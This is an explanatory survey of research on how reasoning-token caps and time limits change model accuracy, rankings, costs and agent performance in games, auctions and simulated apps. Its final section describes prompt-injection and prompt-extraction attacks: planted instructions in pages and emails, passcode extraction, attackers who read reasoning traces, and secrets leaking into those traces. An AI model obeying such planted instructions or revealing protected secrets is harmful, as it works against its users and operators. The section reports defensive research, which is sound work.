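Difficulty therefore affects the crossover in two opposite ways. Harder problems need longer traces, which moves the crossover to a larger budget. In the lower-scoring run on MATH-500 at 2,048 tokens, for example, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on solved 81.4% of the easiest problems and 21.6% of the hardest. But the model also scores lower on harder problems with reasoning off, so reasoning has a lower score to match, which moves the crossover to a smaller budget. The crossover came later on MATH-500 than on GSM8K. On BBH it came soon after 1,024 tokens, earlier than on GSM8K, even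 though the model scored much lower on BBH with reasoning off.

An operator can estimate the crossover from a small sample of test problems. When Nie and colleagues calibrated the formula on random samples of 50 GSM8K problems, its predictions across several caps were off by about 3.5 points on average.

### From two modes to two models

The two curves in the formula can come from different networks. In an invented example, model A is right on 95% of the problems it finishes and model B on 85%, but A writes longer traces. Unfinished answers count as wrong.

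| Cap | A finishes | A's accuracy | B finishes | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 40% | 38.0% | 90% | 76.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 98% | 93.1% | 100% | 85.0% |

A buyer who saw only the second row would choose A, and would get half of B's accuracy under a 1,000-token cap. The two models are equally accurate when A finishes 85/95, or about 89.5%, as many problems as B.

This kind of reversal can happen only if the model that finishes less often under a tight cap is more accurate when it does finish. If one model is both quicker and more accurate, it leads at every budget, and a single score ranks the pair correctly. The GSM8K reversal between LLaMA-3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B follows the same pattern as this example, with LLaMA in the place of B.

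### Why a larger model can lose more

If a larger model writes longer traces, a cap cuts off more of them and *F* falls, even though the model is better at the task. Nie and colleagues report this pattern within the Qwen family. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, turning reasoning on lowered accuracy by 36.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 77.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 77.1 points for Qwen3.5-27B. The 27B model solved 95.5% of problems with reasoning off and 18.4% with it on, because only 0.7% of its traces finished. At 4,096 tokens, in a sample of 200 problems, it still solved fewer with reasoning on (87.5%) than with it off (98.0%).

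The paper's figures don't fit well with its explanation that this is an effect of model size. Qwen3.5-9B is barely larger than Qwen3-8B, yet its loss is twice as big. The two models belong to different generations, and the newer one generates much more text, with a median of 993 tokens per problem against 540. Qwen3-32B is a fairer test of size because it is from the same generation as Qwen3-8B and four times as large. On 120 GSM8K problems at 512 tokens, it scored 98.3% with reasoning off and 60.0% with it on. That gap of 38.3 points is close to Qwen3-8B's 36.2. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-32B's two modes were tied, though that test used only 40 problems.

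So trace length explains the loss, and model size matters only when larger models produce longer traces. An operator who replaces a model with its successor but keeps the old token cap could lose accuracy even if the two models are the same size.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a hard cap. An announced limit or a lower effort setting can change the trace itself, and with it *F*, *C* and *U*. The formula also leaves out the cost of tokens used below the cap. At the GSM8K crossover the two modes are equally accurate, but reasoning uses almost five times as many tokens, so an operator who pays by the token would still turn reasoning off.

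It also doesn't predict how well a model does without reasoning, and that can decide which mode scores higher. On GSM8K, Xu and Chen found that Qwen3-14B scored 24 points higher with reasoning capped at 512 tokens than with reasoning off, and Intern-S1-mini scored 29 points higher. This was despite the mode without reasoning having nearly three times the token allowance. On the questions that both modes answered, reasoning was far more accurate. This is surprising given the 93.1% that the smaller Qwen3-8B reached without reasoning. One possible explanation is that the models in this test wrote out fewer steps when reasoning was off. Whatever the cause, a tight cap is not by itself a reason to turn reasoning off.

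Finally, the formula needs a rule for scoring unfinished replies, which is easier to set in arithmetic than in a safety test.

### Separate budgets for reasoning and answer

Since the reasoning trace and the answer share one token limit, an obvious fix is to reserve some tokens for the answer. Nie and colleagues first tried reserving half of a 512-token cap. Accuracy on GSM8K was 56.0%, the same as in an ordinary 512-token run in the same experiment. The paper concludes that the trace was too short to be useful, but the reservation may never have taken effect. The two runs also match in average length and in the share of replies that hit the cap, which would be odd if the software had stopped the reasoning at 256 tokens.

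Another version of the repair clearly changed the result. The model reasoned for up to 256 tokens, and then the software passed the trace back to the same model with reasoning off and allowed 256 tokens for an answer. Accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 18.0% when the reasoning and answer shared a 256-token cap. This recovered most of the loss, but the model still scored higher, at 87.0%, with reasoning off from the start.

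The paper's main procedure, IRIS, adds a filter for easy problems. The model first tries each problem with reasoning off, and the software accepts the reply if it finishes within a small cap. Otherwise the model reasons up to a limit. If it hasn't finished by then, the same model reads the partial reasoning with reasoning off and writes an answer under a separate cap. The researchers also ran a version with the same filter but a shared cap for the reasoning and the answer, to isolate the effect of the separate answer. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 in percent.

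| Method | 2,048-token reasoning limit | 4,096-token reasoning limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off throughout | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| Reasoning on, shared cap | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Filter, then reasoning with a shared cap | 55.0 | 71.8 |
| Filter, then reasoning with a separate answer cap | 67.2 | 74.0 |

With a separate answer cap, the model trails reasoning off by only 1.2 points at 2,048 tokens, down from 13.6, and beats both plain modes at 4,096. The filter contributes almost nothing to these gains, since the version with a shared cap scores about the same as plain reasoning. The gains come from switching the model out of reasoning mode to write its answer. If it stays in reasoning mode and gets a few hundred more tokens, it mostly uses them to continue the trace.

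At the 2,048-token limit, the repaired method still used more tokens per problem than the model with reasoning off (1,573 against 585) and scored slightly lower. A strengthened version with a larger answer allowance and a retry reached 78.8% using 2,645 tokens. Taking the majority answer from five replies with reasoning off may work about as well for a similar number of tokens. It reached 76.6% using 2,685, and the difference could be chance.

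The repair also depends on a useful trace. With Qwen3.5-27B limited to 512 reasoning tokens on GSM8K, 80 of 200 problems reached the reasoning stage, and a version of the procedure with up to three rounds got 3 of them right. That version scored 60.0% overall, below the 67.5% the model scored with reasoning off and a 256-token cap. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, IRIS averaged 79.5% for this model, compared with 45.0% when reasoning and answer shared a cap. The paper gives no score with reasoning off at a comparable cap, so it's unclear which mode would have scored highest.

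The serving software can also end the reasoning and move on to the answer without a second request. Xu and Chen used a setting that ends the reasoning after 512 tokens and then allows up to 1,500 more for the answer. Compared with a 512-token cap shared by the reasoning and the answer, this cut truncation and produced more readable answers in 9 of their 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In two others, there was almost no truncation to remove. The setting both forced the reasoning to end and allowed many more tokens in total, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

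Answers can be more readable and still be wrong. On a set of questions about aging and survival, Qwen3-14B scored 40.4% with the forced end and 20.3% with reasoning off. Giving the same answer to every question would have scored 53.9%, more than either.

### Forced answers and a second reader

One model can answer a question from a reasoning trace that another model wrote. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* reports tests of this from September and October 2026, using unfinished traces from seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks (35 model-benchmark pairs). The model that read the traces was Jev, from TypeSafe AI, which scores a fixed set of options without writing any text. It received the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the trace.

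The comparison condition forced the reasoning model to answer when its budget ran out. This experiment mostly did so with a new request that showed the model its own unfinished trace and required it to name an option at once, whereas Sun and colleagues interrupted the model with a "Time's Up!" message. Both methods kept the model's own answer if its trace finished within the budget.

With a reasoning budget of 1,500 tokens, average accuracy was 75.8% with Jev and 71.7% with forced answers, compared with 76.9% for complete reasoning. Jev did significantly better than forced answers in 17 of the 35 pairs, and significantly worse in none. Its advantage fell from 8.4 points at 500 tokens to almost zero at 16,000. On GPQA-Diamond, however, accuracy with Jev at 1,500 tokens was 6.3 points lower than with complete reasoning.

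Forcing the models to answer was enough on its own to make a short reasoning trace better than none. They averaged 53.4% when they had to answer immediately and 65.5% after up to 500 tokens of reasoning. But the immediate answer was only a letter, a much weaker baseline than Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, which could write out its working. The result therefore doesn't show that forced answers would have removed the reversal on GSM8K.

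The results also show how the repairs affect the ranking of different models. The table gives each model's average accuracy in percent over the five benchmarks and the share of its traces that finished within 1,500 tokens, averaged from the paper's figures for each benchmark.

| Model | Finished by 1,500 tokens | Complete reasoning | Forced answer at 1,500 | Jev at 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 47 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
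| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76 | 79.0 | 76.5 | 77.7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 46 | 78.8 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74 | 78.2 | 74.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 44 | 77.6 | 74.3 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 52 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46 | 70.0 | 59.9 | 70.2 |

If the operator cut off every model at 1,500 tokens and counted unfinished replies as wrong, DeepSeek V4 Flash would beat Qwen3.7 Plus, which ranks first with complete reasoning. Qwen3.7 Plus could score no more than about 47%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash would score at least 52%, even if every trace that the cap cut off would have led to a correct answer. With forced answers, the two models tie at 74.3%. With Jev, the second reader, Qwen3.7 Plus leads again by 1.4 points, though a lead that small could be chance.

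Forcing an answer lowered GPT-OSS 120B's score by 10.1 points compared with complete reasoning, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's by only 2.5. Part of this difference may come from how the answers were forced. For GPT-OSS and GLM-5.3 Flash, the researchers closed the trace and made the model continue from the word "Answer", instead of sending a new request. Jev's average advantage was 7.2 points for these two models and 2.9 for the other five, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from differences between the models.

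The models rank in nearly the same order with Jev as with complete reasoning, but the ranking partly reflects Jev's own ability. Jev scored 68.0% from the questions alone, higher than the reasoning models scored when forced to answer at 500 tokens. A strong reader moves every model's score toward its own. With Jev, GPT-OSS scored slightly higher after 1,500 tokens than it did alone with complete reasoning. That is good for a user who wants correct answers, but a tester comparing the reasoning models would be measuring each model's combined performance with Jev.

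The combination of reasoning model and Jev may not be the best purchase either. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, ran alone at low effort on four of the benchmarks. It cost less than the combination at 1,500 tokens in all 28 comparisons and was at least as accurate in 18.

### When reasoning runs out before it fails

All these repairs concern reasoning traces that a cap interrupts. Raising the cap is simpler, but it doesn't always let the model finish. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 77 hybrid models, those with a working reasoning switch, on one very simple task. The model must give the exact number of identical items in a string, such as the letter "a" repeated between commas. Its counting capacity is the length up to which it is right more than half the time. Turning reasoning on left the median capacity unchanged, while the median model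 used 224 times as many tokens.

Sixteen of the reasoning modes used up the cap of 8,192 tokens before they began to miscount, so their measured capacity was only a lower bound and the comparison with reasoning off was biased against them. Dai and Fan reran these sixteen with 32,768 tokens. The median change across all 77 models rose only from zero to one item, but individual models changed much more. DeepSeek V3.2 counted to 12 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it counted to at least 70 under the smaller cap and at least 80 under the larger one.

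For two models, the larger cap changed which mode scored higher. Kimi K2.6 counted to 76 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it reached 56 before the smaller cap stopped it, and 93 with the larger cap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 320 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it reached 264 with the smaller cap and 331 with the larger one. The evidence for these reversals is weak, because two measurements of the same model's counting capacity can differ by 20% to 30%, and reasoning's lead under the larger cap was 22% for Kimi and 3% for Claude.

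Eight of the sixteen still ran out at 32,768 tokens, seven of them on strings of fewer than 100 items. Writing out such a string once takes only a few hundred tokens. In the saved traces from the original tests, some models counted the string over and over, and sometimes reached the right number and then abandoned it, which suggests how the remaining tokens can get used up. Gemma 4 26B counted to 83 with reasoning off, but only to about 40 with it on, under either cap. In the formula, *F* stops rising well before it reaches the share needed for a crossover, and a larger budget then lengthens the trace without producing an answer.

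## Thirty models under token and time limits

Most of the ranking reversals under a hard token cap come from replies that stop before they reach an answer. Forcing every model to answer before its tokens run out removes that cause. In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested whether the ranking of models by capability still changes under that kind of limit. They studied 30 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Of these, 21 were ordinary instruction-following models, three were trained for mathematics and six were reasoning models.

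All 30 models answered GSM8K and MATH-500, once with a hard cap and once with the "Time's Up!" interruption, which forces an answer. The forced answers scored higher until the limit was loose enough that both methods scored the same, so the study reports only forced answers from then on.

The researchers also tested three prompts. One asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. "Coarse to fine" asked for a brief analysis with an initial answer, then detailed reasoning. "Answer and verify" asked for a quick answer, then a step-by-step check.

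### The prompt can change the winner

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, for five of the models. The first two columns are for forced answers at 175 tokens. The last is for a hard cap of 4,096 tokens, which barely restricts any of the five on these easy problems.

| Model | Step by step, 175 tokens | Answer and verify, 175 tokens | Step by step, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 48.1 | 78.2 | 91.9 |
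| Qwen-2.5 14B | 39.0 | 82.8 | 94.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 56.3 | 88.8 | 95.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 65.1 | 67.4 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 76.9 | 83.2 | 90.8 |

With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen-2.5 7B beat the 14B model at limits from 100 to 400 tokens, although the 14B model is better when it has enough tokens. Both leads are larger than chance would explain. Even if the two models' successes overlapped as little as possible, McNemar's statistic would be about 12 at 175 tokens and about 8 at 4,096. The reversal therefore holds even when the models are forced to answer.

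Reply length is still the likely cause. The 7B model's replies were about 14% shorter on average, so it finished more problems within the limit. Both models were highly accurate on the problems they finished and made many mistakes when the software interrupted them. In the two-part accuracy formula, a forced answer raises the score on unfinished problems, but not to the level of the score on finished ones.

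With the answer-and-verify prompt, the 14B model regained its lead at the same 175 tokens. The prompt also reversed the order of Qwen-2.5 7B and the DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. Among all 30 models, Gemma-2 27B ranked first at 175 tokens with the step-by-step prompt, but only 13th at the loose limit. With answer-and-verify, Qwen-2.5 32B ranked first.

Answer-and-verify prompting probably helps because the model has already written a quick answer when it is interrupted. It doesn't help every model. The Qwen models trained for mathematics ignored the requested format, and the DeepSeek models wrote their usual reasoning trace first. Gemma-2 9B scored slightly lower with answer-and-verify than with step-by-step prompting. A ranking at a given token limit should therefore be reported with the prompt used.

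Instruction-following models also beat reasoning models under tight limits on the harder benchmark. On MATH-500, with the step-by-step prompt and 225 tokens, Qwen-2.5 32B scored 46.2% and QwQ, a reasoning model of the same size, scored 35.6%. With loose limits, QwQ led by 87.6% to 81.0%, though it needed 8,192 tokens for that score and was only one point ahead at 4,096. The 10.6-point and 6.6-point gaps are both statistically significant at the 5% level, regardless of which problems each model solved.

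Changing the limit did not, however, change the order of Microsoft's 7B and 14B Phi-3 models on MATH-500. The paper presents them as an example of a small model beating a larger one under tight limits, but the 7B model also scored slightly higher under a loose limit, by 50.8% to 49.6%.

### From tokens to seconds

A token limit gives two models the same amount of text, but not the same amount of time. To write each token, the processor has to read nearly all of a typical model's parameters from memory, so a model with twice as many parameters takes roughly twice as long per token on the same hardware. The prompt is much quicker to process, because the software can handle its tokens together. Since latency is this reading time plus the time spent writing the output, the number of tokens that fit within a time limit is

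output tokens = (time limit − reading time) / time per token.

In an invented example, a 14B model and a 7B model each need 0.2 seconds to read a question. The 14B model then takes 24 milliseconds to write each token, and the 7B model takes 12. A five-second limit leaves each model 4.8 seconds for writing, so the 14B model can write 200 tokens and the 7B model can write 400.

Suppose the 14B model is more accurate at every token count. It scores 65% with 200 tokens and 82% with 400, while the 7B model scores 60% and 78%. The 14B model then leads under any token limit. But under the five-second limit, the 7B model wins by 78% to 65% because it can write twice as many tokens. With 20 seconds, the 14B model can write 825 tokens and the 7B model 1,650. If the accuracy of both has levelled off by then, the 14B model leads again.

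Sun and colleagues used their timings from the A800 processor to convert the token results into seconds. They compared Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B with the step-by-step prompt. On both benchmarks, the 7B model led under tight time limits, and the 14B and 32B models overtook it as the limit loosened. On MATH-500, the 14B model was 2.6 points ahead of the 7B model at 225 tokens, so the 7B model's lead under tight time limits there probably comes from both its speed and its shorter replies.

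The researchers recommend models of around 7B parameters for devices with strict time limits. That size may not be best elsewhere, because newer models have replaced all 30 and the main tests covered only mathematics. A smaller check on science questions and planning problems also found some small models ahead of larger ones, such as Qwen-2.5 14B ahead of 32B in planning. The timings come from a single type of processor, and the conversion doesn't include delays from other users' requests on a busy server. The study measured only whether answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether a time limit changes which model is safest.

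The best size also depends on the task. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, tested Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5B to 14B in a stock-trading simulation and in the video game Street Fighter. In the simulation, the fastest trader gets the best price. With all models running at the same numerical precision, the 14B model took 801 milliseconds per decision and made a daily profit of 23.1%, while the 7B model took 394 milliseconds and lost 12.9%. (The test used one day's prices for two stocks, so the percentages say little about real trading. The 14B model also ran on several processors.)

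In Street Fighter, a 3B model that took 222 milliseconds did better than the 7B model. The 1.5B model was faster still, at 142 milliseconds, but did worse than both. The game accepts only about five actions per second, so replying in under 200 milliseconds brings no benefit.

### Agents against a running clock

Converting tokens into seconds assumes that an answer is wrong if it misses the deadline and loses no value if it meets it. But in many tasks, the situation changes while the model reasons. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The World Won't Wait* with six video games that either pause or keep running while the model responds. When a game keeps running, the last command stays in force until the model replies, so a character running toward an enemy continues toward it.

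The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol at medium effort with Jev, the option-scoring model. GPT-6.1-sol took an average of 19 seconds per response and Jev took half a second. Both received text descriptions of the game and the same legal moves. The scores measure progress toward a target on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over ten tasks per game.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, running | Jev, running |
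|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 28.3 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol won five of the six games when they paused for its responses and lost all six when they didn't. The snake moves 1.5 times per second, so it moved about 21 times during the model's median response in the snake game, which left the model little control. The experiment tested only these two extremes, so it doesn't locate the crossover between them. Finding it would require running the games slower than normal. The experiment also didn't test GPT-6.1-sol at low effort, where it might have lost less.

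Responding quickly wasn't enough to score well either. Among the 13 models that Pan and colleagues tested with the games running, a 27B model that took 0.82 seconds to respond had the highest average score, 16.6. A 2B model that responded in half that time scored 1.7.

A slow model can still contribute if it does its reasoning beforehand. The researchers had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev to follow. This raised Jev's average from 13.5 to 24.2 with the games running.

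The same kind of reversal can occur between two general-purpose language models. *Gaia2* (2026) includes tasks in simulated apps that an agent must complete at the right time. GPT-5 at high effort and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, completed 34.4% and 26.7% of these tasks when the simulation did not count the time they spent generating text. When it did, GPT-5 completed none and Claude completed 8.1%. GPT-5 at high effort still ranked first overall, with 42.1%, because the other six task categories depended less on speed.

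Time measured on a real clock depends on the speed of the provider's servers as well as the model. To separate the two, *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third kind of clock, which counts the same simulated time per token for every model. At 64 tokens per second, a model that writes 640 tokens before acting uses ten simulated seconds, however fast its servers are. The benchmark has 50 tasks, such as winning a live auction or steering a snake, and the models work from screenshots taken once a second.

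The table gives the percentage of tasks that six models completed at low effort. The real-time column is an average of three runs.

| Model | Paused | 128 tokens per second | 64 tokens per second | 32 tokens per second | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62 | 56 | 44 | 30 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60 | 58 | 54 | 56 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 58 | 24 | 22 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 32 | 34 | 26 | 18 |
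| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 8 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were nearly tied when the tasks paused. As each token took more time, Gemini's score barely fell, while Claude's fell by half. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 26 points at 128 tokens per second but trailed it by 10 at 64. Each task is worth two points, so the 10-point gap is five tasks and could be chance.

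GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI designed for fast interaction, ranked last when the tasks paused but matched Claude Opus 5 in real time. At 64 tokens per second, it was 22 points behind Claude. Tang and colleagues suggest that fast servers partly explain why it did better in real time. A buyer who needs quick responses benefits from fast servers as much as from a concise model, but the advantage could disappear if the provider changed its hardware or had more customers. The choice to report results by tokens, time or money therefore affects the ranking.

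### When a cap is worth its saving

If nothing happens while the model reasons, the only reason for a cap is cost. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, measured how much money a cap saves and how much it loses, using a task with an exact answer. A bidder knows what an item is worth to them and chooses from five or seven possible bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. The best bid has the highest expected profit:

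expected profit = chance of winning × (value − bid)

For instance, a bidder who values an item at $100 might choose between a $60 bid with a 50% chance of winning and a $90 bid with a 90% chance. The first has an expected profit of $20 and the second $9.

The researchers gave 216 such menus, based on eBay closing prices, to six open models with 4B to 14B parameters. They presented each menu in three different orders, for 648 decisions per model. In one set of runs they made the model reason for exactly a given number of tokens and then forced an answer. In another, the model could stop by itself within a cap of 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. The table gives the expected profit of the chosen bids as a percentage of the best available. Random choice scored 71.1% and an exact calculator 98.1%. (The calculator falls short of 100% because the researchers scored the bids on a separate set of auctions.)

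| Model | No reasoning | 256 forced | 512 forced | 768 forced | Up to 1,024 | Up to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 77.5 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 | 77.1 | 86.7 | 91.6 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 77.5 | 82.3 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 76.9 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 98.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 71.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 84.6 | 95.6 |
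| Granite-8B | 74.0 | 74.9 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 91.2 | not tested |

The models' ranking changes here too. Granite-8B leads at 512 tokens and DeepSeek-8B at 768, while at the loosest cap DeepSeek-8B and the three Qwen models are practically tied. Most of the models gain almost nothing from the first 256 tokens of reasoning, and DeepSeek-8B does slightly worse with them than with reasoning off. An operator limited to 256 tokens would do better to turn reasoning off for this task than to let the model start a calculation it can't finish.

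DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models lost mainly because their reasoning ended too soon. With up to 4,096 tokens, they closed 99% to 100% of the gap between their score without reasoning and the calculator's. Reasoning at that limit cost 0.45 to 1.11 cents per decision, compared with 0.22 to 0.75 cents at the 768-token limit. At 768 tokens, their bids earned on average $23 to $36 less per decision than the calculator's, although the most expensive product, Cartier watches, strongly affects that average.

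The calculation would be different for smaller stakes. Extra reasoning pays for itself when

profit at stake × improvement in the share obtained > cost of the extra tokens.

DeepSeek-8B gained the least of these four models from the looser cap, 2.8 percentage points over its score at 768 tokens. If the additional tokens cost half a cent, a generous estimate, the gain covers their cost once the best available profit exceeds about 18 cents. In the eBay test, the smallest such profit was $1.75 and the median was $48. A cap could make sense for an agent that bids a few cents at a time.

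A looser cap helps only if the cap caused the loss. Granite-8B usually stopped after about 560 tokens and never reached the 1,024-token cap. It miscalculated profits or correctly identified the best bid and then chose a worse one, so more tokens would probably not have helped. Phi-4-mini lost much of its value because the researchers asked for its answer without first marking the end of its reasoning. Adding that marker took almost no extra tokens and raised the share of the gap it recovered at 768 tokens from about 42% to 84%. The truncation rate is a useful first check of whether the cap caused a loss. For the four models that the cap hurt, the rate was between 46% and 86% with a 1,024-token cap and at most 1.1% with a 4,096-token cap.

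Khaleti and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated advertising market, but they tested only small models, on a problem that a real operator would solve with a calculator. They expect losses to be at least as large in more complex decisions, which they did not test.

The person who sets the cap may not be the one who loses money. When the models answered wrong, they tended to choose the highest bid on the menu, and when winners pay what they bid, the extra money goes to the seller. The researchers estimate that replacing the models' bids with the calculator's would cut sellers' revenue by $13,000 to $55,000 per 1,000 decisions. A platform that takes a share of sales and runs its customers' bidding agents would spend less on tokens under a tight cap and could earn more from the agents' mistakes.

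## Resisting injected instructions and protecting secrets at different reasoning lengths

The experiments so far measured whether a model gets its task right, but a limit on reasoning can also change how easily an outsider can make the model act against its users or operators. In a *prompt injection*, the outsider hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, to try to make the model follow them instead of its user's request. In *prompt extraction*, someone tries to make the model reveal confidential text from its instructions, such as a password. Longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to work out whose instructions to follow, but also to write the confidential text in its reasoning trace.

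### OpenAI's early result

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI first reported the protective effect of longer reasoning, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at several levels of reasoning. In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker could fill with anything. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the researchers had inserted instructions to output a certain word. In most settings, the attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned more, and the success rate often fell to nearly zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

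More reasoning did not always help. Some attacks failed at the lowest level of reasoning but succeeded at slightly higher ones. The researchers think the model at first lacked the computation to follow the attacker's instruction to multiply the right answer by seven. A model on a tight budget can therefore look resistant when it is only too limited to obey. At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in replies with the longest 5% of traces than in those with traces of medium length, which the researchers attribute to unproductive loops.

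Results were mixed for harmful requests, where it is often debatable whether an answer breaks the rules. An automated attacker that could repeatedly rephrase its request succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Forty human testers, who did not know which level they faced, needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed.

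The paper gives no token counts, which are what an operator would most want to know. It describes the method only as letting the models spend more compute on reasoning, which sounds closer to an effort setting than to a cap, and the charts don't show where a limit of 1,000 tokens would fall. The scores also cover only the final output, which is normally all that an outsider receives from these models.

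### Open models from 100 to 16,000 tokens

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with known token budgets. They tested 12 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, at budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. When a reasoning trace reached its budget, the software closed it and forced an answer. If the model tried to finish sooner, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The budget therefore set the length of the trace, whereas an ordinary cap sets only a maximum.

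The test of injected instructions used 500 prompts from the SEP dataset. Each prompt contains a task, a text to work on, and an unrelated question inserted into the text. It also warns the model not to follow any instructions in the text. The score is the share of prompts in which the model ignores the inserted question. These questions are harmless, so the test measures whether a model keeps instructions separate from data, but not whether it would resist an attempt to steal information.

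The researchers tested prompt extraction with 570 cases from Tensor Trust, a dataset of attacks from an online game. In each case, the model's instructions include a secret passcode and forbid revealing it, and the model then receives a hostile message designed to extract it. The model passes if its reply does not contain the exact passcode, so a reply that reveals half of it still counts as safe.

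The third test used 450 harmful requests in 45 categories from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini classified each reply as a refusal or not, and the score is the share of requests refused.

Longer reasoning helped on the first two tests. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the injected questions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. It protected about 60% of the secrets at the smallest budget and about 80% at the largest. The software forced an answer every time, so truncated replies can't explain these gains. Even with 16,000 tokens, the model followed about a quarter of the injected questions despite an explicit warning.

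Wu and colleagues think reasoning helped because of the warning, since a model with more tokens can notice and apply the rule. The harmful requests came without such a rule, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

### When outsiders can see the trace

All these scores count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning traces alone, the result reversed, and scores fell as reasoning got longer. With DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-14B, the share of traces that did not contain the answer to the injected question fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. The model's score for keeping secrets out of its trace fell by roughly 60%. On harmful requests, the models' scores dropped by 20% to 40%.

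The paper explains this with a simple bound. Suppose that at every position in the trace, whatever the model has written so far, the next token has at least a probability *p* of being unsafe, for example by revealing the secret. The chance that any one token is safe is then at most 1 − p, and the chance that all *L* tokens are safe is at most (1 − p)^L. So the chance of at least one unsafe token is at least

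1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is 0.0001, or one in 10,000, this gives

- 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%, for a trace of 100 tokens
- 1 − 0.9999^16,000, or about 80%, for a trace of 16,000 tokens.

The bound depends on the strong assumption that the risk never falls below *p*. A model that decides early to withhold a password may have almost no chance of writing it later, and if the risk shrinks fast enough, the total risk levels off well below 100%. Without the assumption, it is certain only that extending a trace can't make it safer to show, because the earlier text is still there.

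Results from another experiment don't fit a constant risk per token. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, put invented personal details such as phone and card numbers into a prompt, asked for them back, and counted any repetition in the trace or the answer as a leak. DeepSeek-R1 70B leaked in 53.3% of runs whether the limit was 138 tokens or 1,035. If the risk per token were constant and the replies filled the limit, the rate at 1,035 tokens would be above 99%. Apparently, what leaked depended on the kind of data and the wording of the question, and the model usually leaked it early or not at all.

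### Unsafe text and unsafe actions

A trace can score low even when the model behaves correctly. Suppose that the injected question asks for the capital of France, and the trace reads, "The document also asks for the capital of France. That's Paris, but I should ignore it." This would probably count as a failure, although the model has done what its user wanted. Wu and colleagues accept that their trace results matter little for prompt injection, since the attacker usually wants to change what the model does. The trace matters more when it contains a secret, or dangerous instructions that the model then refuses to give, because anyone who can read the trace can obtain them.

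Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, give evidence that noticing an injection is separate from obeying it. They ran agents repeatedly through simulated banking tasks that involved reading a message with planted instructions. Where repeated runs ended differently, most runs that obeyed discussed the planted instructions early in the trace, but so did nearly half of those that resisted.

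The decision also took time to form. When the researchers restarted Qwen models 30% of the way through a trace, 73% of the new continuations ended the same way as the original run. When they restarted 70% of the way through, 84% did. A limit that interrupts the reasoning could therefore stop the model before it has reached a decision.

Seeing a model's reasoning trace can still help an attacker who only cares about the model's actions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that automated attacks were stronger when the attacker could see the defending model's reasoning.

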